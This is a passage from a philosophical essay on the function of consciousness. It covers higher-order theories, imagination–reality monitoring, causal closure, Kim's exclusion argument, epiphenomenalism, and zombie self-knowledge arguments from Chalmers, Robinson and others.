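None of this is epiphenomenalism, because a higher-order thought is a brain state and has effects like any other. It can make the woman say "I'm thirsty", and if she is wrong about what she wants, her mistaken belief may influence what she thinks next. Rosenthal claims only that such effects are too small and varied to benefit her reliably, so natural selection would not have favoured them.

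Critics have objected that consciousness obviously has a function, so a theory on which it has hardly any must be wrong. Rosenthal replies that if independent evidence shows that consciousness does little, that evidence supports the theory that predicts this. His reply is fair, but its strength depends on the evidence, and the study of the cars no longer provides much.

### Deciding whether to go on thinking

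In *The Causal Role of State Consciousness*, Seli (2013) accepts a higher-order theory and agrees with Rosenthal that higher-order states don't improve first-order reasoning. But he thinks they let us reason about whether to continue that reasoning.

Suppose a student has a timed test with five problems and keeps doubting the first answer. Checking the answer requires only thoughts about mathematics, but the student can't work out from those thoughts alone that this is a bad time to be checking. To conclude "I should stop worrying about this and start the next problem", the student has to represent the worrying. Someone who spends a lecture wondering what to have for dinner is in the same position, since the question is reasonable but the timing is wrong.

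Seli uses this to explain why difficult thinking tends to be conscious. A person dividing 330 by 15 in their head may notice that it is taking too long and reach for a calculator. Checking progress like this is most useful when a problem is hard, so higher-order states would often accompany hard thinking even if they did nothing to solve the problem.

He gives a similar account of stopping an action at the last moment. You can prevent a kick caused by a doctor tapping your knee by stiffening your muscles, but if your leg is about to kick because you have decided to kick, you need to cancel the decision. Seli argues that to respond in the right way you have to represent the decision as the cause. He says it would count against him if brain recordings showed that the activity representing the decision plays no part in the activity that cancels it.

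Some changes of mind need no higher-order state. Seli admits that if somebody in flamboyant clothes walks into the lecture, the listener's thoughts will change course without the listener reasoning about them. Rosenthal could add that we can learn about our own thoughts by observing ourselves, which wouldn't make them conscious. But silent thinking leaves little behaviour to observe, so the student in the test would seldom find out about their thoughts in time. Seli's examples therefore make a good case that direct awareness of one's own thinking is useful, though not for thinking in general.

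### Telling perception from imagination

Another possible use concerns perception, which Rosenthal's 2008 argument didn't cover. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, consider someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door. The brain could do this with a complete copy of its perceptual system, but that would be very wasteful. Copying just the image of the couch wouldn't work, just as a photograph of a video game can't show what happens next. The efficient solution is to use the perceptual system itself, and brain recordings suggest that people do. The brain must then avoid mistaking imagined events for real ones, a problem that Sritriratanarak and Garcia described in animals that plan.

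Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain must weigh several clues to tell whether an image is real or imagined, perhaps using the same prefrontal circuits that assess how reliable a perception is. Detail alone is not a reliable clue because some imagined scenes are detailed, and neither is the effort it took to produce an image, because some imagined images come to mind unbidden.

People sometimes confuse perception with imagination. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes a classic experiment in which people looked at dimly lit pictures while describing objects, and thought they were imagining what they saw. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested each participant only once, so nobody could learn to expect real images. They found that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge the mixture real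 if it is strong enough.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau thinks the function of consciousness is this kind of monitoring. According to *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, he thinks a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex classifies activity in sensory areas as either noise or input from the senses, and a perception becomes conscious when the mechanism classifies the activity as input.

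A brain needs to tell perception from noise, so the monitoring is certainly useful, but it is less clear that the monitoring produces experience. People consciously imagine things while knowing that they are imaginary, so an image can be conscious without being judged real. Rosenthal's point about executive function also applies here, because a mechanism could mark a signal as reliable without representing that *I am seeing something*.

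### Higher-order states about nothing

If the higher-order state is separate from the first-order state, one might occur without the other. Block objects that a person could then have a higher-order thought about a pain that doesn't exist. If the thought is enough for experience, it would seem to the person exactly as if they were in pain. But the theory was supposed to explain what makes a pain conscious, and in this case there is no pain.

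The answer affects what experience causes. On Rosenthal's account, the first-order state causes most of the effects of pain, such as pulling a hand away, but the higher-order thought would determine how the pain feels. A person with only the first-order state would show most of these effects and feel nothing, while a person with only the higher-order thought would say that it hurts but might show few of the other effects.

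Rosenthal replies that the theory doesn't predict such cases, and that one could add that they never occur. This doesn't help much, because we can still ask which state the experience would belong to if they did. His better reply is that awareness sometimes does misrepresent what the mind is doing. In change blindness, people fail to notice an obvious change in something they are looking at. They think they still see it as it was, although there is evidence that their visual system has registered the change. But this is a case of misdescription, not of a missing state. The brain might also contain visual representations of both the old and new appearance.

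Brown, in *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*, accepts the consequence that Block finds unacceptable. He holds that experience consists in having the right sort of higher-order representation, whether or not a first-order state matches it. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, argue that there is empirical evidence for experiences that no first-order state matches. On this view, we no longer have to ask what a first-order state gains by being conscious, because the experience is the higher-order representation and has whatever effects that representation has. Whether those effects are useful remains open.

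Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025) describes a project in which supporters of rival higher-order theories design experiments together to test the theories directly. On "sparse" theories, the higher-order state only marks a first-order state as strong or reliable, so only the visual system represents an apple's redness and roundness. On "rich" theories, the higher-order state represents these properties as well. One experiment will compare the two kinds of theory using the way perception adapts to a stimulus, and another will scan people's brains while they perceive and imagine things.

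In a third experiment, hypnotists will suggest to people that a red apple is green. If they then saw green while their visual areas still signalled red, that would favour theories that allow misrepresentation. It will be hard to show that they really see green and are not just saying what the hypnotist suggested.

### Systems with and without higher-order states

If an ambitious higher-order theory is true, a system without higher-order states has no experience, however capable it is. If Rosenthal is also right about function, such a system could reason, plan and act about as well as a person. All its desires would be unconscious, like the woman's thirst while she was on the phone. This would support the nomological reading of conscious inessentialism for most activities, but not for those that depend on knowing one's own mind. If Seli is right, the system would also be worse at noticing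 when it should stop working on something.

Rosenthal's account of language suggests that such a system might later develop conscious thoughts. If it talked and learned to explain what others said by what they thought, it could come to apply the same explanations to itself automatically. Its thoughts would then be conscious, even though nobody had designed them to be and the system gained little from their being conscious.

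On a higher-order theory, a system that has suitable higher-order states would have experience, whatever it was made of. It is hard to say which states are suitable, and *Meta-representations as representations of processes* notes that this becomes a problem as soon as someone tries to build them into an AI system. A laptop keeps a list of the programs it is running, but hardly anyone thinks this makes the programs conscious. A higher-order theorist can answer that a running program isn't a mental state, or that an entry in a list isn't a thought. Either answer requires an account of what makes something a mental state, and higher-order theories don't provide one.

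## How the closure of physics leads to epiphenomenalism

On a higher-order theory, experience can have effects because it consists of brain states. Someone who thinks experience is not physical can't explain its effects this way. Suppose a woman rests her hand on a radiator that is slowly heating up. When her hand starts to hurt, she moves it away. She would say she moved because of the pain. But a physiologist could in principle trace the movement back through her muscles and nerves to activity in her brain, without mentioning what anything felt like.

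The difficulty comes from four claims that each seem plausible but can't all be true:

1. Experience has physical effects.
2. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Experience is not physical.
4. Physical events do not routinely have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.

If the pain moves her hand and closure is true, some brain activity is also enough to move it. If the pain isn't physical, it is something other than that brain activity. The movement then has two separate causes, and so does everything else people do because of what they feel. Baysan, in *Rejecting Epiphobia*, sets out a similar conflict using a hand on a hot stove. A radiator is a better example, because people often pull away from a stove before they feel any pain.

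Each way out of the conflict gives up one of the claims.

| Claim given up | Resulting view | Why the woman's hand moves |
|---|---|---|
| Experience has physical effects | Epiphenomenalism | Brain activity moves the hand and also causes the pain, which does nothing |
| Causal closure | Interactionist dualism | The pain helps to move the hand, and physical causes alone would not have been enough |
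| Experience is not physical | Physicalism | The pain is brain activity, or consists of it |
| Double causes are not routine | Overdetermination | The pain and the brain activity would each have moved the hand without the other |

The argument gives nobody a reason to become a dualist. It only shows what dualists have to choose between.

Few of them choose overdetermination. Two gunmen might hit the same victim at the same moment, but it would be strange if this happened in every shooting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) adds that people wanted the pain to make a difference, and overdetermination doesn't give them that, because if the brain activity was enough, the woman would have moved anyway. Nor could anyone have evidence that the pain was a cause, because the physical causes would already explain everything it was supposed to do.

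### The evidence for closure

Closure restricts what can cause a physical event, but it allows physical events to have non-physical effects. *Varieties of Causal Closure* points out that the physical world could be closed even if a punch in the gut caused pain in a non-physical soul. An epiphenomenalist can therefore accept closure and still say that the brain produces experience.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) describes how scientists came to believe in closure, drawing on a history by David Papineau. In the early seventeenth century, many held that only the impact of one piece of matter on another could change how something moved. Leibniz saw that this meant Descartes' non-material mind could not move the body. Newton's physics made such influence possible again, because it allowed forces that act without contact and did not limit what kinds could exist.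 Early Newtonians readily added mental and vital forces to gravity and magnetism.

In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted that energy is never created or destroyed. Hermann von Helmholtz used this principle to argue against the idea of a life force. According to a later account quoted in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, he reasoned that if a life force could switch off a body's gravity for a moment, someone could lift the body without effort, let the gravity return, and get work out of its fall. Anyone who repeated this would have a perpetual motion machine.

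But energy conservation doesn't rule out mental forces altogether. The body might store and release a mental kind of energy according to strict laws, and the phrase "nervous energy" survives from a time when many people thought it did. The case against such energy came later, when physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found nothing that required forces unknown outside living things. Papineau adds that other apparently special forces have turned out to reduce to a few basic ones.

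In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb argues that this still falls short of closure, even if there is no mental energy. Closure also requires the assumptions that nothing can redistribute energy without supplying some, and that a non-physical event could affect matter only by adding or redistributing energy. Gibb rejects the second assumption, because an event can contribute to an effect by stopping something else from preventing it. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* gives the example of a fighter plane that escorts a bomber and shoots down an enemy about to attack it. The fighter helps to destroy the bomber's target without passing any energy to it. A pain might likewise help to move a hand by stopping something that would have blocked the movement.

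The same paper uses this idea to describe a world that matches ours in every physical fact, including the laws of physics. In that world, one non-physical substance is always about to stop a billiard ball, and another always prevents it. Closure is false there, so the physical facts about our world don't logically imply closure. This is a good reason not to call closure a law of physics, but it gives little reason to doubt closure, since nobody has evidence that such substances exist. If the obstacle to the ball were an ordinary brain process, physiologists might hope to notice it stopping without a physical cause.

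Whether closure leads to epiphenomenalism also depends on its exact formulation. Suppose that a brain event causes a non-physical pain, which then causes a second brain event that moves the hand. Closure as usually stated holds here, because the first brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, even though it moves the hand only through the pain. *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics* argues that standard versions of closure fail to exclude non-physical causes and that a stronger version needs more evidence. Baysan's version excludes this case by requiring a sufficient physical cause at every time when the event has a cause, so something physical must already be enough to move the hand when the pain occurs.

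Physiological evidence gives this stronger principle some support. If pains were causal links between brain events, some nerve cells would fire without an adequate electrical or chemical trigger, and nobody has found any that do. But nobody has traced every cause of even one deliberate movement, so closure remains an extrapolation. The physicist Kent (2026) argues in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that any effects of consciousness missing from present physics would have to be very subtle, because physics already describes living creatures so well. Kent still assigns a probability of 0.2 to there being undiscovered physical laws connected with consciousness. Quantum events may have no sufficient cause, so defenders of closure usually add that physical conditions fix the chances of such events.

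Baysan asks why property dualists should accept closure, since physicalists use it to argue against them. Dualists can reject closure, but they need a reason to think the evidence for it is incomplete. That evidence comes from the study of nerves and forces and doesn't presuppose physicalism.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that many physicalists also face the problem, even though they think the pain is nothing over and above the brain activity. His target was non-reductive physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all the mental facts but mental properties are not identical to physical ones.

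The usual reason for denying that mental and physical properties are identical is that very different physical states might amount to the same mental state. An octopus may feel pain although its nervous system is quite unlike ours, so being in pain can't be the same property as having a certain kind of activity in a human brain. Non-reductive physicalists say that this brain activity "realises" pain in humans and that something else realises it in octopuses.

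Applied to the radiator, Kim's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The woman's brain is in a state, N, that realises her pain.
2. N is enough to make her hand move.
3. Being in pain is not the same property as being in N.
4. The movement doesn't have two separate sufficient causes.
5. So it is her being in N that moves her hand, and not her being in pain.

The pain can't even make her annoyed with the radiator, because her annoyance also depends on a state of her brain, and N is enough to produce that state too. Mendola (2022), in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*, takes Kim to conclude that, if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical ones.

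Donald Davidson's claim that each individual mental event is also a physical event does little to avoid epiphenomenalism. Baysan points out that a red brick can break a window without its colour making any difference. Likewise, the woman's pain might move her hand because of its electrical properties, not because it hurts.

The same reasoning may apply to much more than consciousness. When a hurricane flattens a house, the particles that make up the hurricane are enough to flatten it, and different particles could have made up a similar hurricane. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether Kim's argument would imply that nothing above the level of fundamental physics causes anything. If it would, most people will conclude that the argument contains a mistake rather than deny that hurricanes flatten houses.

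### How physicalists reply

The most direct reply is that the pain and N are identical. Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, defends this reply by distinguishing a type of property from a particular instance of it, such as the roundness of one apple. The woman's pain is a particular physical instance in her brain, and the octopus's pain is a different one. Both belong to the type pain because they are sufficiently alike, just as scarlet and crimson things are all red. The instances are the causes, and the woman's pain is the same instance as N, so her movement has only one cause.

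Someone might ask whether a person's pain moves her hand *because* it is a pain or because it is physical. Robb replies that this question makes sense for a brick, which has a colour as well as a weight, but not for an instance of pain, because the painfulness is the bad feeling itself rather than something that has the feeling as a further feature. This is a good answer if the feeling is physical. Robb allows that if the zombie argument is sound, the identity reply fails, and we would have to give up either closure or the claim that the mind has effects.

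Other physicalists accept that the movement has two causes but deny that this is objectionable. Karen Bennett contrasts the pain and N with the two gunmen. Either gunman would have killed the victim if the other had not fired. The pain and N would be like the gunmen only if the hand would still have moved had N occurred without the pain. But a physicalist thinks N could not occur without the pain, so there is no such case. Dualists can't use this reply if they think N could occur without the pain, as it would in a zombie.

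Bennett's reply shows that the pain is not a second gunman, but it doesn't explain how the pain contributes, which Sydney Shoemaker's "subset view" tries to do. On his view, N has many causal powers, including whatever lets it show up on a brain scan, and the powers of pain are some of them. The power to make the woman move her hand belongs to both N and the pain, so it is exercised only once. Kim objected that this assumes pain has causal powers, which is what he was questioning.

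Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect. If a pigeon that pecks at anything red is shown a crimson tile, it pecks because the tile is red, not because the tile is crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, the woman would have moved her hand if a slightly different brain state had realised her pain, but not if she had felt no pain. On this account, the pain is a better candidate for the cause than N.

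The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicalists can restate closure without mentioning causes, so closure can survive even if the movement has a mental cause instead of a physical one. Prior physical conditions still fix, by law, what the woman's body does, although we might not call every detail of them a cause. A non-physical pain would therefore still be unnecessary. A general cause can also be physical. The temperature of a gas is more general than the exact movements of its molecules, yet it is just their average kinetic energy, and pain may be a general state of the brain in the same way.

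Interventionists about causation hold, roughly, that A causes B if someone could change B by changing A. Pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring on a storm, so falling needles don't cause storms. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober use this kind of test against Kim. Long-tailed mice have long-tailed offspring, but if scientists cut off the parents' tails and leave their genes alone, the offspring's tails are as long as ever. This shows that the parents' genes, not their tails, affect the offspring's tail length. To show in the same way that N, not the pain, causes an effect, one would have to remove the pain and keep N. If N realises the pain, that is impossible, so it makes no sense to demand that the pain add to N's effects.

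Michael Baumgartner replied that if nobody can change the pain while keeping N fixed, the test can't show that the pain moves the hand either. Interventionists can answer that a fair test of the pain should let whatever realises it change too, as happens when a doctor gives an anaesthetic. That answer seems reasonable from a physicalist, who doesn't regard N as separate from the pain. It is less convincing from a dualist who thinks that N causes the pain by a law of nature, because N could then cause both the pain and the hand's movement, just as a drop in air pressure both lowers a barometer's needle and brings a storm.

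Some philosophers concede that N alone "produces" the movement, the way one billiard ball pushes another, but say that the pain is a cause in a weaker sense. Epiphenomenalists can agree, because they only wanted to deny that the pain produces the movement.

### The "causal stance"

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, argue that the conflict arises because people confuse causation with what physics describes. A physical law relates quantities but doesn't specify which is the cause. For example, force equals mass times acceleration, but we can change a thing's acceleration by applying a force, and normally can't change the force by altering the acceleration. The "physical stance" describes a system by its laws, and the "causal stance" adds facts about what changes what. They conclude that physics requires only that earlier physical states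 determine later ones, not that all causes be physical.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi illustrate this with a two-level model. The lower level consists of the states of neurons and their connections. The upper level selects some of the networks that these neurons form and arranges them into an equation, for example one that requires two networks to give the same result in either order. A feedback mechanism then adjusts the neurons until the equation holds. When the upper level selects a different equation, the neurons change to fit it. They suggest that consciousness influences this selection, much as attention does, and so affects the brain indirectly.

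The upper level is a cause in the interventionist sense, as a thermostat's setting is a cause of a room's temperature. But it is not an additional influence on the neurons. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that replacing the symbol for causation in their model with an ordinary equals sign gives a single physical system whose earlier states determine its later ones. The selection depends on the physical state of a neural circuit. They also say that they are not challenging Kim's argument, which they think concerns a different kind of case.

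The model gives a causal role to a pattern of control in the brain, which many interventionists would already have granted. It doesn't show that experience has a causal role, because Ohmura and Kuniyoshi take no position on felt qualities considered by themselves, and a zombie's brain could contain the same two levels. For someone who thinks that experience is not physical, the causal stance only redescribes the problem, because it preserves determinism and so still leaves nothing for a non-physical pain to change.

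### Whether possible zombies make experience idle

When the woman's zombie twin rests her hand on the radiator, she also takes it away after a minute, although she feels no pain. One might conclude that the pain can't be what moves the woman's hand, since the same movement happens without it.

But the same movement may have different causes in the two worlds, as with the woman and her twin outside the café. So Chalmers can answer Perry's objection that zombies seem conceivable only to people who already think that experience has no effects.

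Perry's objection is stronger if the zombie world must also run on our physical laws alone. Kent describes it in roughly this way, as a world with the same initial physical state, laws and random quantum events as ours. If pains alter what happens in our brains, a world that ran on those laws without pains would soon differ from ours. Kent nevertheless finds zombies conceivable and rejects epiphenomenalism. These two positions are consistent because Kent means that zombies are conceivable given present physics, and suspects that present physics is incomplete.

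The possibility of zombies therefore implies epiphenomenalism only if our world is physically closed, in the stronger sense, and its events do not routinely have two sufficient causes. This inference is the exclusion argument again, and anyone who doubts closure can reject it.

In *Zombies explained*, Polger replies that something else might do the causal work of experience in a functional duplicate. This reply is less useful for strict physical duplicates, because they have no extra physical part to take over that work. Only a difference in laws or non-physical causes could explain why pain matters in our world and not in theirs.

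David Lewis argued that dualists can't avoid epiphenomenalism even by giving up closure. Suppose that the taste of Vegemite has a non-physical quality that makes people pull a face. A different quality, under a different law, could have made them pull the same face. Everything physical would then be the same, so Lewis inferred that it makes no difference which quality the taste has. But this shows only that another quality could have had the same effect. Denis Robinson noted that the same reasoning would make the intrinsic properties of quarks epiphenomenal too, since other properties, under other laws, could have played the same role in physics.

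### Why some people accept epiphenomenalism

Frank Jackson accepted a limited form of epiphenomenalism in 1982. He believed, because of his knowledge argument about Mary, that the felt qualities of experience are not physical. Since he also accepted closure, he concluded that these qualities have no physical effects, though they might affect other mental states. He later abandoned the view. William Robinson still defends a more thorough version, which also rests partly on closure.

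Epiphenomenalists sometimes add an argument from the complexity of the brain. A simple sensation depends on a very complicated pattern of nerve activity, and so does a movement. It seems easier to suppose that the first pattern causes the second than that the simple sensation produces a pattern so complicated.

Most philosophers find the view incredible. Baysan quotes Jerry Fodor, who wrote that if his wanting did not cause his reaching and his itching did not cause his scratching, "it's the end of the world". Jackson's version is less drastic, because wanting could still cause reaching even if the feel of an itch caused nothing. But this version is hard to maintain. If the feel caused someone to believe that they itch, and the belief caused them to say so, the feel would have a physical effect. An epiphenomenalist must say either that the feel doesn't cause such beliefs or that the beliefs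 cause nothing, which makes it hard to explain how people know what they feel.

Epiphenomenalists answer the charge of absurdity with a diagram. Adapted to the radiator, it looks like this:

```
     pain
      ↑
brain activity  →  signal to muscles  →  hand moves
```

The brain activity causes both the pain and the signal to the muscles. The pain therefore regularly comes just before the movement without causing it, as a falling barometer comes before a storm. It may still be true that the woman would not have moved without the pain, because normally a lack of pain would mean that the brain activity had not occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that when someone touches a hot stove and pulls away before feeling anything, the pain doesn't cause the movement, and slower cases might work in the same way. Benjamin Libet's experiments on the timing of decisions suggest that people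 can be wrong about what causes their movements.

We cannot simply observe our pains moving us, because everything we observe fits equally well with the epiphenomenalist view that a brain state causes both the pain and the movement, while the pain itself causes nothing. We can push a barometer's needle and see that no storm follows, but nobody can change a pain and leave the brain alone. The case for epiphenomenalism therefore depends on the closure of physics and on the arguments that experience is not physical. Someone who is surer that pain makes people move than that it is non-physical can reasonably use the same reasoning to argue for physicalism.

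James's old objection, that useful things tend to feel good and harmful things bad, is harder to answer with the diagram. Kent restates it by arguing that experience seems so well designed to reward and deter that, if it has no effects, it is implausibly fine-tuned. Robinson replies that the brain has sensory systems, which cause feelings, and a reward system, which makes an animal repeat or avoid what it has just done. Natural selection would make these systems work together, and "pleasure" just refers to whatever the reward system produces in consciousness when it encourages repetition. This explains why eating produces the state we call pleasure, but not why that state feels pleasant instead of horrible, which was James's question. Kent's own alternative is also unfinished, and Kent admits to still struggling even to sketch a model that gives experience effects and explains why it suits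 our needs so well.

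## How a zombie could say and believe that it is conscious

After taking her hand off the radiator, the woman might say, "That hurt." An epiphenomenalist has to say that activity in her brain, not the pain, caused both her words and the movement of her hand. Many people who could accept that pain doesn't move their hands find it much harder to accept that pain doesn't cause them to say they are in pain.

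Chalmers calls this difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgment, and he illustrates it with his own zombie twin. The twin spends long days at a computer writing chapters about the mysteries of consciousness. He says he loves deep greens and purples, and he argues with zombie materialists, who are right about his world. No miracles occur there, so his behavior must have an explanation, and it can include only physical processes. The same processes go on in Chalmers, so they also explain, without appeal to experience, why he wrote *The Conscious Mind*.

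### Why it is a paradox

Chalmers derives the problem from four claims, all of which he thinks are probably true:

1. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The physical facts imply which judgments people make about experience.
3. The physical facts do not imply that anyone has experience.
4. People know that they have experience.

A "judgment" here is just a state that disposes someone to say certain things and draw certain conclusions, so zombies can make judgments. If closure holds and judgments in this sense are physical, physics can explain every judgment about experience. If the physical facts don't imply experience, the same explanation would work even if no one had experiences. That fits badly with the claim that people *know* they have experiences. When someone knows that there is water in a glass, the water is normally part of the reason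 they believe it. Beliefs that we can explain without assuming their objects exist, such as beliefs in flying saucers, tend not to be knowledge.

An explanation can often account for something without naming it. A neuroscientist could explain, without using the word "memory", why a man hums a tune. The explanation would still describe his memory at work, because remembering is just storing information and using it later. Chalmers thinks experience is different because no description of neurons implies that anything is felt.

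Physicalists who find zombies conceivable therefore also face a milder version of the paradox. They can say that the woman's pain is a brain state and that it caused her words. Chalmers objects that a scientist could explain the words completely without learning that anything hurt. This seems tolerable, because a chemist who had never heard the word "water" could explain how H2O dissolved a lump of sugar, and it would still be true that the water dissolved it.

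The paradox matters more for judgments about experience itself, such as "I am having a red sensation" and "Sensations are mysterious", than for judgments about objects. An account of the visual system is enough to explain the judgment "That is a red tricycle".

### What the zombie's words mean

A zombie's claim to be conscious must be true, false or neither. In *Zombie Killer*, Thomas (1996) argues that each answer causes problems for people who think zombies are possible.

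If a zombie's claim to be conscious is false, the zombie is either lying or mistaken. Thomas rules out lying, because a zombie would need an extra mechanism to control when it lies, and then it would not work as we do. The mechanism would also miss many occasions for lying, because questions about consciousness can be asked in ordinary words. For example, we can ask what Mary learns when she leaves her black-and-white room with only words such as "see", "red" and "know", which a zombie uses truthfully every day.

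Thomas also finds it puzzling that a zombie could be honestly mistaken, because honest mistakes usually come from bad reasoning and the zombie twin reasons exactly as well as the human. But someone who had spent their whole life in a perfect simulation could reason flawlessly and still be wrong about nearly everything, for lack of good evidence. Thomas's more serious objection is that if zombies can be honestly mistaken about being conscious, we need some reason to think that we are not mistaken too.

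The zombie's claim might instead be true, if its words mean something slightly different from ours. Thomas argues that "qualia" can't have a different meaning for zombies, because philosophers use that word for what zombies lack. He is right about the technical term, but ordinary words may differ in meaning. Carruthers and Veillet later suggested that a zombie's "this feeling" refers to one of its internal states. "That hurt" might also be true when a zombie says it about its brain state, while "No physical process could feel like this" would still be false.

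It is also hard to maintain that only the zombie's talk about consciousness is meaningless. "I have a jabberwock in my pocket" is false rather than meaningless, even though jabberwocks don't exist. And a zombie who says "I believe I have qualia" seems to be telling the truth. The alternative is that nothing a zombie says means anything, not even "The coffee is hot." Searle, who ties meaning closely to consciousness, could accept this. Thomas finds it very hard to believe that a being whose remarks always suit the occasion means nothing by them.

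Chalmers mostly treats his zombie twin as mistaken in believing that it is conscious, though he allows that the twin may lack the full concept of consciousness. He then has to explain how he knows he isn't making the same mistake.

### The self-stultification objection

If epiphenomenalism is true, perhaps nobody can know that it is. Philosophers call this the self-stultification objection. Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, takes a careful version of it from William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism. Applied to pain, it runs:

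1. A report of pain can express knowledge only if the pain helped to cause the report.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, pains never help to cause reports.
3. So if epiphenomenalism is true, reports of pain never express knowledge.

The conclusion would undermine both everyday self-knowledge and the case for epiphenomenalism. Epiphenomenalists rely partly on injured people's reports of pain to conclude that injuries cause it, and Jackson's argument about Mary assumes that she could know she had learned something. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robinson, an epiphenomenalist, calls this kind of objection the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism.

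Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, made a similar objection more bluntly in 2008, in a passage that Chalmers (2018) quotes in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. Yudkowsky distinguishes the Chalmers who has experiences from an "outer Chalmers" who moves the fingers on the keyboard. He argues that the outer Chalmers would type the same papers if there were no experience, and so has no good reason to type them. If the papers are right, it is by "a separate and additional miracle". Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right only by coincidence when the room is at 20 degrees.

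### Whether a common cause is enough

Robinson rejects the premise that a report of pain can express knowledge only if the pain helped to cause it. He thinks the premise seems plausible because something similar is true of perception. In Strøm-Hansen's example, you know that there is a penguin in the bathtub only if the penguin helped to cause your belief. Knowledge of your own pain may work differently. According to Robinson, a report of pain expresses knowledge because people would not normally report a pain unless they had one, whereas the thermometer would show 20 degrees in any room. An epiphenomenalist can explain why pains and reports go together, because the same brain activity causes both.

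In support, Robinson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that interactionists need something similar. They think a pain causes a brain event, which causes further brain events, until the person speaks. The later events carry knowledge of the pain, although the pain didn't cause them directly and nothing in them records how they came about. They seem to be knowledge because they would not have occurred without the pain, and epiphenomenalists can say that too. The argument is good but not conclusive, because an event's history can matter without leaving a trace, just as a forged signature is still a forgery even if it looks exactly like the real one.

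Dwayne Moore objected that two effects of one cause can be unrelated. In his example, a twig hits a rock in a stream and knocks off two grains of sand. One drifts down the left fork and stops at the bank, and the other goes down the right fork and catches on a log. We can learn nothing about the first grain from the second. Strøm-Hansen replies that the grains ended up where they did by chance, whereas epiphenomenalists think a law of nature connects the brain activity with the pain. That answers the objection, because we can learn from a falling barometer that a storm is coming even though neither causes the other.

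Moore also argued that a report of pain would be right only by luck. If a clock stopped at 5:40 yesterday and you look at it at 5:40 today, you have a true belief about the time but no knowledge. Likewise, the brain activity that causes pain in our world causes an itch in other possible worlds, so we are lucky to be in a world where the report is right. Strøm-Hansen answers that by this standard no clock could tell anyone the time, since any clock is broken in some possible world. The stopped clock is unreliable because it is wrong for most of the day in *this* world.

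Robinson also describes how people learn words for sensations. A child hears adults say "sour" around lemons. Lemons cause a certain kind of activity in the child's brain. That activity causes a sensation and, once the child has learned the word, also causes the child to say "sour". In normal conditions the word therefore matches the kind of sensation that sour things give that speaker. This helps to explain how people could know *which* sensations they have, but not how they know that they have any, because a zombie child would learn the word in the same way.

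### Evidence for the laws

All of this relies on laws that connect brain activity with experience. Michael Pauen asked in 2006 how an epiphenomenalist could have evidence for them. The laws are additional to physics, so there are possible worlds with our physics but without these laws. Even if people know what they are feeling now, to establish a law they must also remember what they felt on other occasions. But if experiences have no effects, someone's memories would be the same whatever they had felt yesterday, even if they had felt nothing.

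Alexander Staudacher replied that this resembles the demand to prove that you are not a brain in a vat. Nobody can meet that demand, yet physicists carry on with their work. Robinson adds that physicalists face a similar challenge. A sensation might be identical to a combination of brain activity and a phase of the moon, with memories depending on the brain activity alone, and memory could not rule this out.

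The comparison only partly succeeds. We have good reason to believe in tables because they explain what we see, whereas past experiences with no effects would explain nothing about what we now remember. But an epiphenomenalist who knows what they are feeling now can still reasonably infer that the laws producing this feeling probably didn't begin this morning. This inference depends on knowing about the present feeling, and Robinson's appeal to reliable laws can't provide that knowledge if we need it to justify believing in the laws.

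Robinson has often defended epiphenomenalism by arguing that its rivals have just as much trouble with self-knowledge. If they do, self-knowledge is no reason to prefer another theory, which is all his defense needs. De Brigard (2014), in *Self-Stultification Objection*, tries to return the burden of proof to Robinson with two counterarguments to one of his objections to a key premise. It seems fair to ask Robinson to show more than equal trouble, because physicalists and interactionists can both say that a pain causes the belief that one is in pain. People come to know about most other particular events in the same way, through beliefs that the events cause.

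### Knowing experience by acquaintance

Chalmers doesn't think a reliable link is enough, even if there is one. Someone who relied on it could never rule out that it had failed, so they could conclude only that they were probably not a zombie. Chalmers thinks we are certain that we have experiences. He thinks causal theories of self-knowledge fail for the same reason, because any causal link might have been missing.

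Chalmers argues that the pain itself justifies the belief that one is in pain. Having an experience already puts a person in a close relation to it, which he calls acquaintance. This relation is more basic than belief and provides evidence for beliefs. His zombie twin forms the same judgments by the same physical processes but lacks this evidence.

Chalmers supports this by pointing to how philosophers construct sceptical stories. They say that you might be a brain in a vat having exactly the experiences you are having now. If they said instead that you might be experiencing flashing lights and a deafening noise, you could reject the story at once, because your experiences are part of the evidence you start with. People can still be wrong about their experiences. Someone who is distracted may misdescribe what they feel, and people form no beliefs about many of their experiences.

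The obvious objection is that Chalmers would have held the belief even without the experience. Chalmers replies, "So what?" He argues that he would then have lacked the evidence, but he actually has it. This reply is too quick, because a person can have evidence without basing a belief on it. A juror who decided before the trial that the defendant was guilty may hear excellent evidence of guilt, but that evidence isn't why the juror believes it. Similarly, if someone would have held the same belief without the pain, the pain seems to be evidence that they have but don't use.

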